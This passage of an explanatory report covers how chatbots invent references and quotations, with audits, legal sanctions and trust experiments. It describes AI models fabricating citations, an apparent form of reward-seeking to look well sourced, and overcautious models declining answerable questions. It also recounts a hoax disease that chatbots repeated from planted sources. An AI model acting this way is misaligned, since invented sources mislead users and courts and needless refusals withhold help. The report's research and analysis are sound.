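| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

GPT-5 lost 7 right answers and avoided 30 wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro had the worst trade-off of the four, losing 10 right answers and avoiding 19 wrong ones. Even that is worthwhile if a wrong answer does a little more than half as much harm as a right answer does good. But all four models score lower with the check on a benchmark that counts only right answers.

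The method also means running the model three times for each question, which costs money and time.

When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the questions, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. With no penalty, they had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of declining, and accuracy rose slightly. A developer who used this kind of test would therefore have a reason to adopt the check. This is the best evidence for the proposal, but it shows only what the test would reward. Developers may still choose models for other reasons.

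A model is too cautious when it declines questions it could have answered. This happened more often when Nguyen and colleagues strengthened the parts of their models that favour declining. A student who asks for Watson and Crick's paper on DNA and gets "I can't confirm that reference" has learned nothing, and may stop taking such replies seriously.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that their net score may be too harsh, because a model could reach zero by refusing everything. They suggest that a later version might subtract only half a point for an error, so that guessing would raise a model's expected score when its confidence was above 33 per cent. Kalai and colleagues would test models at several penalties, some of them much higher. The higher penalties make more sense for references, because a student can search a library catalogue after a refusal but may build an argument on an invented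 article.

### Whether companies want a cautious chatbot

Changing the benchmarks would not change what customers want. An "I don't know" disappoints users immediately, while an invented answer seems helpful until someone checks it, as Steven Schwartz found. If users prefer a chatbot that always answers, a company whose model declines a third of their questions may lose them to a competitor, however well the model ranks.

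Better marking may not be enough. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* acknowledges that users seldom tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. The company therefore has to choose a level of caution for them. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but they don't put numbers on the differences. A company can follow that ranking and still let its model guess quite often.

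Cautious chatbots might still sell despite this objection. OpenAI released a model that declined about half of a set of hard questions, and Google released the two Gemini 4 models. Neither release shows how users reacted, but people rarely ask questions as obscure as those in the benchmarks. A cautious model would decline ordinary questions far less often, so its users might hardly notice.

The demand for confident answers also depends on the task. Someone who wants ideas for a birthday present loses little if one of them is poor, but a law firm that files an invented ruling may have to pay a penalty. Some tests for professional software already reflect this difference. Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of legal work with Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. The current version of the benchmark checks each document against the sources and gives no credit for work that contains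 a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

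## Ten models asked for references: how many were invented

Researchers measure how often chatbots invent references by asking models for references and looking up each one. One of the largest such audits is *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, by M. Z. Naser, an engineer at Clemson University, who collected 69,557 references from ten models in early 2026. By Naser's main measure, the share of invented references ranged from 11.4 per cent for the best model to 56.8 per cent for the worst. However, more than half of the references counted as invented were probably garbled versions of real ones.

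### What Naser asked for

The ten models, mostly small or medium-sized, came from six companies and included OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Naser left out the largest models and those specialised in reasoning, and none of the ten had access to a search engine.

The prompts covered 101 topics in structural engineering, climate and environment, biomedicine, and AI. For each topic, one prompt asked for the most important and influential papers and another for the most significant advances from 2020 to 2025. Naser sent each prompt three times. The instructions were to cite only papers the model was confident exist, but also to list at least eight, so a model that was confident about only five could not do both.

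A second set of prompts supplied a list of papers and told the model to pick the five most relevant. A third set asked it to explain the topic without citing anything.

### How a reference is scored

A program searched for each reference in three scholarly databases (Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar) and scored the match out of 100. The title counted for up to 60 points, and the authors and the year for up to 20 each. To compare two titles, the program divided the number of words they shared by the total number of distinct words across both.

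Suppose a model cites "Homework load and sleep duration in adolescents", but the real paper, by the same authors and from the same year, is "Homework burden and sleep duration in teenagers". The titles share five of their nine distinct words, which earns 33 points, and the matching authors and year add 40, for a total of 73. Naser's main measure counts a reference as real only if it scores at least 80, so this one would count as invented, although a reader could easily find the paper. A reference with the right title and year but entirely wrong authors would score 80 and count as real.

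To check the program, Naser had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, search the web for 225 of the references, 75 from each of three score bands. The number of references in each band can be calculated from the published totals.

| Score | References in this band | Real, out of 75 checked |
|---|---|---|
| 80 to 100 | 40,529 | 75 |
| 65 to 79 | 16,939 | 71 |
| Below 65 | 12,089 | 8 |

If every reference scoring below 80 counts as invented, the overall rate is 42 per cent. But nearly all the references checked in the middle band were to real papers. If the samples are representative, only about 17 per cent of the 69,557 references were to papers that don't exist. That estimate depends on web searches by a small model, which also makes mistakes. The next table shows each model's rate with both cut-offs.

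| Model | References given | Scored below 80 | Scored below 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 7,976 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
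| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The 56.8 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 therefore doesn't mean that more than half of its references were to papers that don't exist. With the lower cut-off, its rate is 22.8 per cent and Kimi K2.5 comes last.

### Inventing references on request

The third set of prompts told the models not to cite anything, and none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal reference. Naser concludes that models invent references because users ask for them, not from any tendency of their own, but the result mainly shows that the models followed the instruction.

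A more informative experiment changed only whether the question asked for citations. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of downloadable models, some base and some post-trained. Asking for citations sharply increased invention in the post-trained models but slightly reduced it in the three base models. The effect of asking differed by 47.8 percentage points between the two groups. A fourth base model, added later, invented more when asked.

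Longer answers can contain more inventions, so Naboulsi also tested asking for a longer answer without mentioning citations. Asking for citations still had the larger effect, by 28.4 points in the corrected analysis and 12.6 in the originally planned one.

One possible explanation is that post-training rewards answers that look well sourced. Naboulsi trained a simple scoring program on surface features of citations, with no information about which works existed. The program scored the post-trained models' answers higher 86 per cent of the time, mainly because they cited more. A human rater who counted sources without checking them would presumably prefer those answers too. But the models may have been following the instruction to cite, and Naboulsi's verdict on the reward explanation is "possibly, but not proven". Settling the question would require changing the reward during training.

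Steven Schwartz's conversation with ChatGPT followed the same pattern, since the invented rulings appeared only after he asked for cases.

### Recent papers and less studied subjects

All ten models in Naser's audit invented a larger share of references when asked for recent papers than when asked for foundational ones. The gap ranged from 12 percentage points for GPT-5-mini to 24 for Llama 4 Scout. Across the models, the rates were 74.1 per cent for recent papers and 55.0 per cent for foundational ones, with every reference that scored below 80 counted as invented.

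Those two figures can't cover all 69,557 references, because the overall rate of 42 per cent doesn't lie between them. In the appendix, the "recent" and "foundational" wordings appear only in prompts without a list of papers, so the figures probably describe those prompts alone. The totals also include papers that models picked from a supplied list, which they had little need to invent, so the rates in the table are probably too low for a student who asks a chatbot for references without supplying any. The rates may be furthest below what such a student would see for the two GPT-5 models, which gave so few references that picks from the lists could make up much of their total.

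The gap between recent and foundational papers and the differences between fields both fit the earlier finding that models do worse on facts rarely repeated in their training text. The rate was lowest for AI, at 26.6 per cent, and highest for structural engineering, at 50.1 per cent. AI researchers post much of their work online for free, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals.

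The rate of invented citations also varies by topic within a single field. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to write literature reviews about three mental disorders and searched for each of the 176 works it cited. GPT-4o invented 4 of its 68 citations (6 per cent) for depression, which researchers have studied extensively. It invented 28 per cent for binge eating disorder and 29 per cent for body dysmorphic disorder, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance.

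GPT-4o invented 17 per cent of the citations in a general review of binge eating disorder, but 46 per cent in a narrower review of digital treatments for it. For body dysmorphic disorder, the general review had the higher rate, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Linardon and colleagues collected only one answer to each of their six prompts. They also asked for at least 20 citations every time, a number that is harder to meet with real studies when a subject has few of them.

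Even when chatbots give real references, they mostly give works that are already famous, so a student who relies on them won't see a fair sample of the field. In Naser's audit, the typical confirmed paper had between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, while a typical paper in the four fields has 50 to 100.

### Newer models

OpenAI's GPT-5-mini did far better than the older GPT-4o-mini, with a rate of 11.4 per cent against 45.3 per cent. But Anthropic's rate rose from 48.8 per cent for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Both trends also appear at the lower cut-off, so garbled titles don't explain them. Naser suggests several possible reasons for Anthropic's result, including changes in the training text, but has no evidence to choose between them.

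Claude Haiku 4.5 had seemed cautious on AA-Omniscience, but that benchmark encouraged models to admit ignorance, while Naser required them to list at least eight papers. This requirement may have made the model less cautious.

The improvement is clear over a longer period. For *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short papers in April 2023 on 42 subjects suitable for first-year students, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge. They searched for all 636 works cited and found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55 per cent of its citations and GPT-4 had invented 18 per cent. Of the citations to real works, 43 per cent of GPT-3.5's and 24 per cent of GPT-4's contained errors.

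Three years later, for *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. These two models rarely invented citations, but some other current models still invent them. Queen and Zou class the 2023 finding as "expired", meaning that a fifth or less of the original effect remains, based on the trend across 20 models. The 55 per cent figure still circulates, but it describes a model from 2023. The prompts covered broad, well-known subjects, so a low rate on them doesn't guarantee a low rate on obscure ones.

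### What an invented reference is made of

Most of the details in an invented reference are usually real. Only 2 per cent of the invented articles in Walters and Wilder's study were attributed to a journal that does not exist. Book chapters were an exception, with 57 per cent of GPT-3.5's invented chapters and 19 per cent of GPT-4's attributed to invented books.

A false reference may name real people who never wrote the work, or list the wrong authors for a real one. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education papers, describes one with a real title and the correct conference but no correct authors. Another gives the title "Exploring the Motivational Role of LLMs in Programming Education", which suits the field but appears nowhere online. It cites the proceedings of a real conference, but they contain no such paper.

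A working link doesn't prove that a reference is real, either. Linardon and colleagues found that 33 of the invented references came with a DOI. Twelve of these codes were invalid, but the other 21 led to real articles on unrelated subjects.

Invented references differ slightly from real ones on average. In Naser's data they named fewer authors, and only 5 per cent used "et al.", the abbreviation for "and others", compared with 22 per cent of confirmed references. Given one invented and one real reference, a program that combined 27 such features could pick out the invented one about 88 per cent of the time, or about 83 per cent for models it had not trained on. But a reader can't reliably spot an invented reference from any one feature, since even the most useful, the year, identified it only 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

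### Agreement and repetition as filters

Naser tested two ways to filter out invented references without a database. Both rely on the tendency of invented references to vary more than real ones. The first keeps a reference only if several models give it in reply to the same prompt, and the second keeps it only if one model repeats it when asked again.

| Where the title appeared | Matched a real paper |
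|---|---|
| One model only | 16.5% |
| Two models | 87.4% |
| Three models | 91.8% |
| Four models | 92.1% |
| Five or more models | 97% |
| One of three attempts by the same model | 28.6% |
| Two or three of three attempts by the same model | 88.9% |

The figure is 95.6 per cent for three or more models together. The second filter needs only one chatbot and three fresh conversations, but about one in nine of the references it kept did not match a real paper.

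Agreement is weaker evidence when the models are closely related. Of all the titles that GPT-5-mini or GPT-5-nano gave, 54 per cent came from both, compared with 15 to 25 per cent for most pairs of models. Related models may make the same error because they learned from similar text. The supplied lists may also have inflated agreement, since models choosing from the same list will often pick the same papers. Naser does not report agreement without the supplied lists.

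The filters also discard real references, because an obscure article may come up only once. This is a serious drawback for a student looking beyond the famous works. The 16.5 per cent figure also makes references that appear only once look less reliable than they are. If a model garbles the title of a real paper, other models are unlikely to garble it the same way, so the reference counts as both unique and unmatched.

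Neither filter tests whether a work supports the sentence that cites it.

### Leading models without a search engine

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested larger and newer models in April and July 2026. The researchers removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and asked the models to supply it. None of the models could search the web. A reference counted as invented only if its title matched nothing in four databases, so a real title with the wrong authors did not count.

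The rate of invention ranged from 10.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4 per cent for Ministral 3B, a very small model. For the five models released in 2026, it was 35.3 per cent. The test was hard because in 50 of the 69 passages the missing reference was itself an invention that had been published, so a suitable paper may not always have existed.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate partly because it declined 52.1 per cent of the requests. Of the references it did supply, 21.3 per cent were invented. Claude Haiku 4.5, which came last in Naser's audit by the main measure, declined 14.9 per cent of requests. The other 24 models declined less than 3 per cent, and most never declined.

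Many references to real papers still had faults, as the results for three of the better models show.

| Model | Real paper with a working identifier | Of those, authors correct | Correct in every detail, out of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 found real papers almost as often as Claude Opus 4.6 but was much worse at naming their authors. According to Topaz and colleagues, models typically got the first author right and invented the rest.

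### Leading models with a search engine

Invention was much rarer when models could search. In July 2026, Liu, Jin and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for studies on 20 medical questions (*Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, 2026). The questions came from new reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, so the researchers could compare the chatbots' choices with those of experts. The chatbots gave 720 answers citing about 7,700 studies.

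Only 23 citations, or 0.3 per cent, could not be traced to a real publication. All 23 came from Claude Sonnet 5, and they made up 0.8 per cent of its citations. Another 3.0 per cent of the citations had a wrong detail, such as the year or the lead author. That share was 5.9 per cent for Claude, 1.5 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.2 per cent for Gemini.

Both tests included GPT-5.5. Without search, about a quarter of its answers did not give a real paper with a working identifier. With search, it invented no references. Search probably explains much of the difference, but the tasks also differed in difficulty. Topaz and colleagues asked for one reference to support a particular sentence, while Liu and colleagues accepted any relevant studies.

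A list of real studies can also be badly incomplete. On average, an answer included 39.2 per cent of the studies that the Cochrane experts used. Gemini had the fewest faulty details, but it cited only about four studies per answer and found 17.3 per cent of the experts' studies. GPT-5.5 cited about 16 and found 63.1 per cent.

A test in physics gave similar results for ChatGPT's Deep Research mode, which searches the web at length before it writes. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) reports that Deep Research invented no references and got every detail right in 78 per cent of those it gave. Gemini invented 21 references in the same test. The older ChatGPT-4o invented only one, but 76 per cent of its references were to real papers and had at least one detail wrong.

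## A prosecutor's imaginary precedent: why search does not end the problem

Chatbots invent far fewer references when they can search the web. But in April 2026 a prosecutor in England relied on a court ruling that does not exist, and she reportedly got it from an internet search.

Ravinder Dhillon is a senior lawyer at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales. She decided to continue prosecuting a boy for a serious offence he allegedly committed when he was 11. In her written record of the decision, she cited "R v J [2024] EWCA Crim 3529" three times. An English lawyer would read this as judgment number 3529 of 2024 from the criminal division of the Court of Appeal. English courts often use initials in cases about children, so the "J" would not have looked odd.

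### What the judges found

A Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed Dhillon's decision six days later, and the boy's lawyers asked the High Court to overturn it. They received the written record only on 7 October, less than two weeks before the hearing, and discovered that the case Dhillon had relied on did not exist. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026), which quotes the judgment at length, reports that both sides agreed on this.

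Dhillon said in a witness statement that the citation was an error and that she had meant *R v JTB*, a 2009 ruling by the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. The boy's lawyers objected that the principles she had drawn from "R v J" were not in that ruling either. They also argued that the principles were wrong in law and contradicted the CPS's own guidance.

On 29 October, in *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions*, Lord Justice Holgate and Mr Justice Wall called Dhillon's explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that it did not affect the outcome. They reasoned that the outcome depended on whether the principles in the record were legally wrong, whatever case Dhillon had cited for them (quoted in Rose, 2026, *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*). The boy's barrister accepted that several were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected her criticisms of the others.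 They dismissed the challenge, which left the boy facing trial in a youth court on 6 November.

The judges' approach makes sense because a person can cite an invented case for a correct statement of the law. In *Payne v. State*, the Georgia Supreme Court instead cancelled an order containing invented citations without deciding whether the order had reached the right result.

### What only the newspaper reported

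The judges did not mention AI or explain where the citation came from. The *Guardian* reported on 3 November that it understood the false reference had appeared in an AI-generated answer during an internet search. The CPS told the newspaper that the error arose "from conducting legal research using the internet". That is consistent with the *Guardian*'s account but does not confirm it, since an ordinary web page can also contain a false citation.

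Other news sites soon repeated the story, sometimes with more certainty. *Åklagare hänvisade till påhittad dom* (Stenlund, 2026), a Swedish article published the same day, opens by stating as fact that AI had made up the case, although it relies on the *Guardian*. Articles that repeat the same report don't add independent evidence.

If the *Guardian* is right, Dhillon used a search engine and got an answer from a language model, which is nearly the reverse of what happened to Steven Schwartz, who chose to use ChatGPT and mistook it for a search engine. Search engines now often show such an answer above the list of results, so people can rely on a chatbot without having chosen to use one, and perhaps without noticing.

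This makes rules about AI harder to apply. EconoTimes' *UK High Court Dismisses Challenge After CPS Record Cites Nonexistent Case* (2026) reports that a CPS document from June 2025 says a suitably trained person should check AI outputs. But a lawyer who thinks she is just looking something up may not realise the rule applies to her. After its internal review, the CPS told the *Guardian* that lawyers must cite case law from trusted legal sources. That instruction is more useful because it applies whether a person or a program wrote the web page.

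The CPS had already admitted to a similar error in an extradition case. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reports that the CPS cited two nonexistent authorities in a document it prepared in 2025, and that a junior barrister carried them over into a second document. The same barrister later questioned them internally, shortly before the other side did. The main written argument, filed in February 2026, did not rely on them, but it contained no warning to the court that they were false.

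### How retrieval works

Retrieval adds a search before the model writes. Suppose a student asks a chatbot with a search engine whether homework cuts into teenagers' sleep. A typical system then works through these steps:

1. The program turns the question into a search, such as "homework sleep duration adolescents". Some systems match keywords. Others convert the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that a question about teenagers also finds articles about adolescents.
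2. The search system picks a handful of documents, out of what may be millions, and extracts the passages that best match the question.
3. The program gives the model those passages together with the question.
4. The model writes an answer, one token at a time, and marks which passage each statement comes from.
5. The program turns the marks into links.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) compares giving a model retrieved text to an open-book exam. If a user asks for the year of an obscure ruling and the model also receives the ruling's database entry, the correct year becomes by far the most likely continuation.

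However, the model still writes its answer by predicting tokens. It can write a sentence that none of the passages supports, or cite the wrong passage. Some products process the passages or the answer further, but the basic procedure has no step that compares each sentence with its source.

### Where retrieval goes wrong

Magesh and colleagues tested legal research tools in 2024 and collected examples of the tools' errors. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), a lawyer's summary of the study, reproduces several.

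Sometimes a search finds nothing relevant because nothing relevant exists. The researchers asked Lexis+ AI, a tool from the legal publisher LexisNexis, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It named *Luther v. Locke*, a real 2010 case that a different judge had decided, when it could have replied that it found no such judge. The search may have returned the case just because of the shared name "Luther", and the model then attributed it to Wilgarten. The ruling wasn't notable either, since only one later opinion outside the same dispute had cited it.

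The search can also find the wrong document. When the researchers asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who misunderstood the facts, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude". The two terms sound alike but are unrelated in law. Most search systems look for similar wording, which doesn't show whether a rule applies in the relevant jurisdiction or is still in force. In another test, Lexis+ AI applied the abortion standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

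A better search would not always prevent that kind of error. Magesh and colleagues point out that a model may have processed far more text in training about a general rule than about an exception to it. It may then apply the general rule even when the retrieved passage describes the exception. The same could happen with an overruled case such as *Casey*, which decades of writing treated as good law.

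In other cases the system finds a relevant document, but the model misstates its contents. Lexis+ AI described a rule from *Arturo D.* as valid and cited the ruling that had overruled it. A ruling that rejects an earlier rule usually describes that rule first, and a model can easily repeat the description without the rejection. Westlaw's tool produced an answer in which the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do.

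Finally, a link can lead to a real document that does not support the sentence citing it. Westlaw's tool generated the claim that a paragraph in the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure described certain deadlines as "jurisdictional", roughly meaning that a court has no power to overlook a missed one. The rules are real but contain no such paragraph. A student who clicks on a link and sees the expected title still has to check whether the document supports the claim.

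### The 2024 tests of legal research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, had advertised retrieval as a cure for invented cases without publishing evidence. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

Magesh and colleagues wrote more than 200 legal questions and registered their plan before collecting the results, so that they could not adjust it to fit them. They put the questions to three commercial tools and GPT-4 and read every answer. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. They counted it as incomplete if the tool declined to answer, did not address the question or gave no source for its claims.

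The table combines figures from the published paper and its earlier version, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). The last column is calculated from the others and leaves out incomplete answers. The ranges for Ask Practical Law AI reflect small differences between the published figures.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | False | Average length | False, out of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words | 21% |
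| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19–20% | 62% | 17–19% | 175 words | 45–50% |

Across all its answers, Ask Practical Law AI was about as reliable as Lexis+ AI. But it did not fully answer most of the questions, and nearly half of its complete answers were false. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but the 2024 version notes that when the two Thomson Reuters tools did respond, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

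Westlaw's answers were the longest, which gave them more room for errors. The researchers counted an answer as false if any statement in it was false, so the rates per statement were lower than those in the table. They also designed the questions to expose weaknesses, and some contained a false assumption, such as one about how Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had voted on same-sex marriage. A lawyer's everyday questions may be easier.

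The 17 to 33 per cent figure includes outdated law and misread rulings, so it does not measure how often the tools invented cases. LexisNexis later said that it had promised real linked citations, not perfection. An answer about Judge Wilgarten that links to a real case is consistent with that promise, even though the answer is false.

### The dispute with the companies

The first version of the study tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only a collection of guides and templates for lawyers, because Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers' repeated requests for access to its main Westlaw tool. Critics objected that this was the wrong product for testing legal research. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports that the company then granted access, and that the Westlaw tool gave false answers nearly twice as often as Lexis+ AI.

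The criticism of the first version was fair, but the second version fixed the problem. Thomson Reuters also said its own tests had found a lower rate, but it did not publish them, so nobody outside the company could compare the questions or the marking. Judging legal answers involves some discretion. When another person re-marked answers, the two verdicts agreed 85.4 per cent of the time.

The stronger objection today is that the products have changed. The researchers finished testing in April 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon afterwards. LLRX points out that the study did not cover LexisNexis's Protégé, from January 2025, or the CoCounsel product that Thomson Reuters released that August. UNC Law Library was wrong to use the present tense in June 2026 when it wrote that legal research systems with retrieval "do" hallucinate "at rates of 17%-33%", because the figures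 describe products from early 2024.

### United States v. Farris

The use of a newer tool has since led to sanctions. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a US appeals court, considered two briefs that Steven Howe, a Kentucky lawyer, had prepared with CoCounsel. Howe represented John Farris, who was appealing a sentence lengthened because he had led others in drug trafficking.

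The judges first became suspicious because the main brief's file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources, though all three sources were real. Howe had repeated two of the quotations in the second brief. The judges could not find similar wording in any other relevant source, so Howe had not simply mixed up his references.

The main brief also misdescribed two of the court's own rulings. It said the court had reversed a longer sentence of this kind in *United States v. Washington*, but the court had upheld it. It also said there was no evidence in *United States v. Anthony* that the defendant had directed anyone, but the defendant had admitted doing so and had won on a different point about how to count the people involved.

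Howe told the court that one of his staff had uploaded documents to CoCounsel to create a first draft, and that he had then worked on it for six hours. He admitted that AI had produced the three quotations and that he had not checked the draft properly. No one had disciplined him in his 40-year career.

The judges refused to pay Farris's lawyer for the appeal, removed him from the case and sent their opinion to the officials who discipline lawyers. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs. The judges held that citing real cases "does not absolve" the first lawyer, and they warned lawyers to be careful even with tools from trusted companies. They cited Magesh and colleagues in support.

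The cases cited in Howe's briefs all existed, so checking for their existence would not have revealed the error. Someone would have had to read *Washington* to learn that the court had upheld the sentence.

The opinion doesn't explain how CoCounsel generated the false quotations. It shows that a 2025 product could still produce them, but one case can't show how often this happens.

### How much search helps current models

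Matthew Lee, the barrister who tracks British cases, knew of only two or three in February 2025. He wrote in October 2026 that he had expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by then, but "was proved wrong" (Lee). The technology did improve a great deal, as the July 2026 tests of chatbots on medical questions show.

In those tests, chatbots with search invented only about one citation in 335. At that rate, about one in 17 students who asked for 20 references would get an invented one. Leading models without search did far worse, though on a harder test.

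Search changes which errors a reader is most likely to see. In the tests with search, wrong details such as the year or the lead author were about ten times as common as invented studies. A student who checks only that each study exists would miss most errors.

Medicine is also a favourable subject for these tests because its studies have good public indexes. Many court rulings are in subscription databases, and lower courts do not publish all of their decisions. The tests also covered chatbots responding to requests for studies. They did not measure the short AI answers that appear above search results, which may perform quite differently.

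### Bixonimania: repeating a false source

A chatbot can also find a document, read it correctly and still give a false answer because the document is false. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, demonstrated this with an eye condition she and her team had invented. They called it "bixonimania" and attributed its symptoms, sore eyes and discoloured eyelids, to blue light from screens.

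In early 2024 the team published two blog posts about the condition and uploaded two papers to a preprint server, a website for research that other scientists have not yet reviewed. They made the hoax easy to spot. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that the lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser" and that the papers thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. At least one of the papers contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up."

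In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini gave blue light as the cause. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit the condition. Some of these answers were to questions that named bixonimania, but others were to questions that only described discoloured eyelids and blue light.

Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show her students how the text used in training shapes a model's answers. But Copilot, at least, had probably fetched the false texts through its web search. The first blog post dates from March 2024, and companies usually need months to train and release a model.

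A citation to one of these papers would be neither fabricated nor misrepresented, because the paper existed with the stated authors and title and described bixonimania. Asking several chatbots would not have helped either, because they could all find the same texts. A reader had to open the paper and notice the jokes, or ask whether any other researchers had described the condition. Some scientists evidently did neither, since they cited the papers in their own work.

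Search could also correct the hoax it had spread. After *Nature* published an article about the experiment in April 2026, several chatbots began to describe bixonimania as invented, but most false sources don't get such coverage.

Professional databases can also take in false texts. When Judge Castel published his decision in *Mata v. Avianca*, he attached a copy of "Varghese" with a watermark that told readers not to cite it. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both added the full text of the invented ruling, with links to other invented cases. Within a few days they replaced the text with an image that readers can view but not find through a text search.

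Both companies now put a warning at the top of decisions that discuss invented citations. A lawyer who opens such a decision will probably see the warning, but it may not reach a language model that receives only a passage from the middle.

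## Why readers believe an invented source

A citation lets readers check a claim. In experiments, it also makes them readier to believe the claim without checking it.

### Trust in a number in brackets

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions on any subject and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers came from GPT-4 and were cut to three sentences at most. One group saw no citations, another saw one per answer and a third saw five. Some participants got citations to web pages that a Google search had found for that answer, while others got citations to pages found for somebody else's question.

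Each citation appeared only as a number in square brackets, and participants had to hover over it to see the web address. Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance.

Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raise trust even when they are random, but their figures support this only weakly. After adjustment for age, education and similar factors, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations. Random citations scored 0.27 points lower than relevant ones, so they raised trust by only about 0.13 points. A gain that small could easily be due to chance, especially as the analysis treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people.

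*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) gives better evidence from a much larger experiment. A representative sample of 4,927 American adults saw answers from Google's AI search. Adding reference links made participants trust the answers more and feel more willing to share them. Invalid links, including broken and invented ones, raised trust as much as valid ones. But the effect was clear for only three of the nine questions, including one about jobs lost to AI, and not for others such as gun control or vaccines.

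In the smaller experiment, 83 of the 197 people who were given citations checked at least one, but the group checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, or about 10 per cent. They checked by moving the mouse over a citation, which showed them only an address. They gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. When they checked a random citation, average trust was 7.55, about the same as for answers with no citations.

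The experiment can't show whether checking lowered people's trust or whether people who already doubted an answer were more likely to check it. People who had checked a random citation still trusted the chatbot's later answers as much as before.

### Who opens the sources

Real sources can help readers reject a wrong answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An imaginary chatbot called Theta answered half of them correctly. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three real, relevant web pages, and some with both. The table shows how often people gave the same final answer as Theta.

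| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

When Theta gave answers without explanations or sources, people agreed with the wrong ones more often than the right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement whether or not Theta was right. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

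Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When people did open one, 60 per cent of their final answers were right, compared with 49 per cent when they had sources but didn't open any. Careful people may both open more sources and answer better, so opening sources may not explain the whole difference. When Theta was wrong, providing sources also raised people's confidence in their final answers from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7, although fewer than a third of those answers were right.

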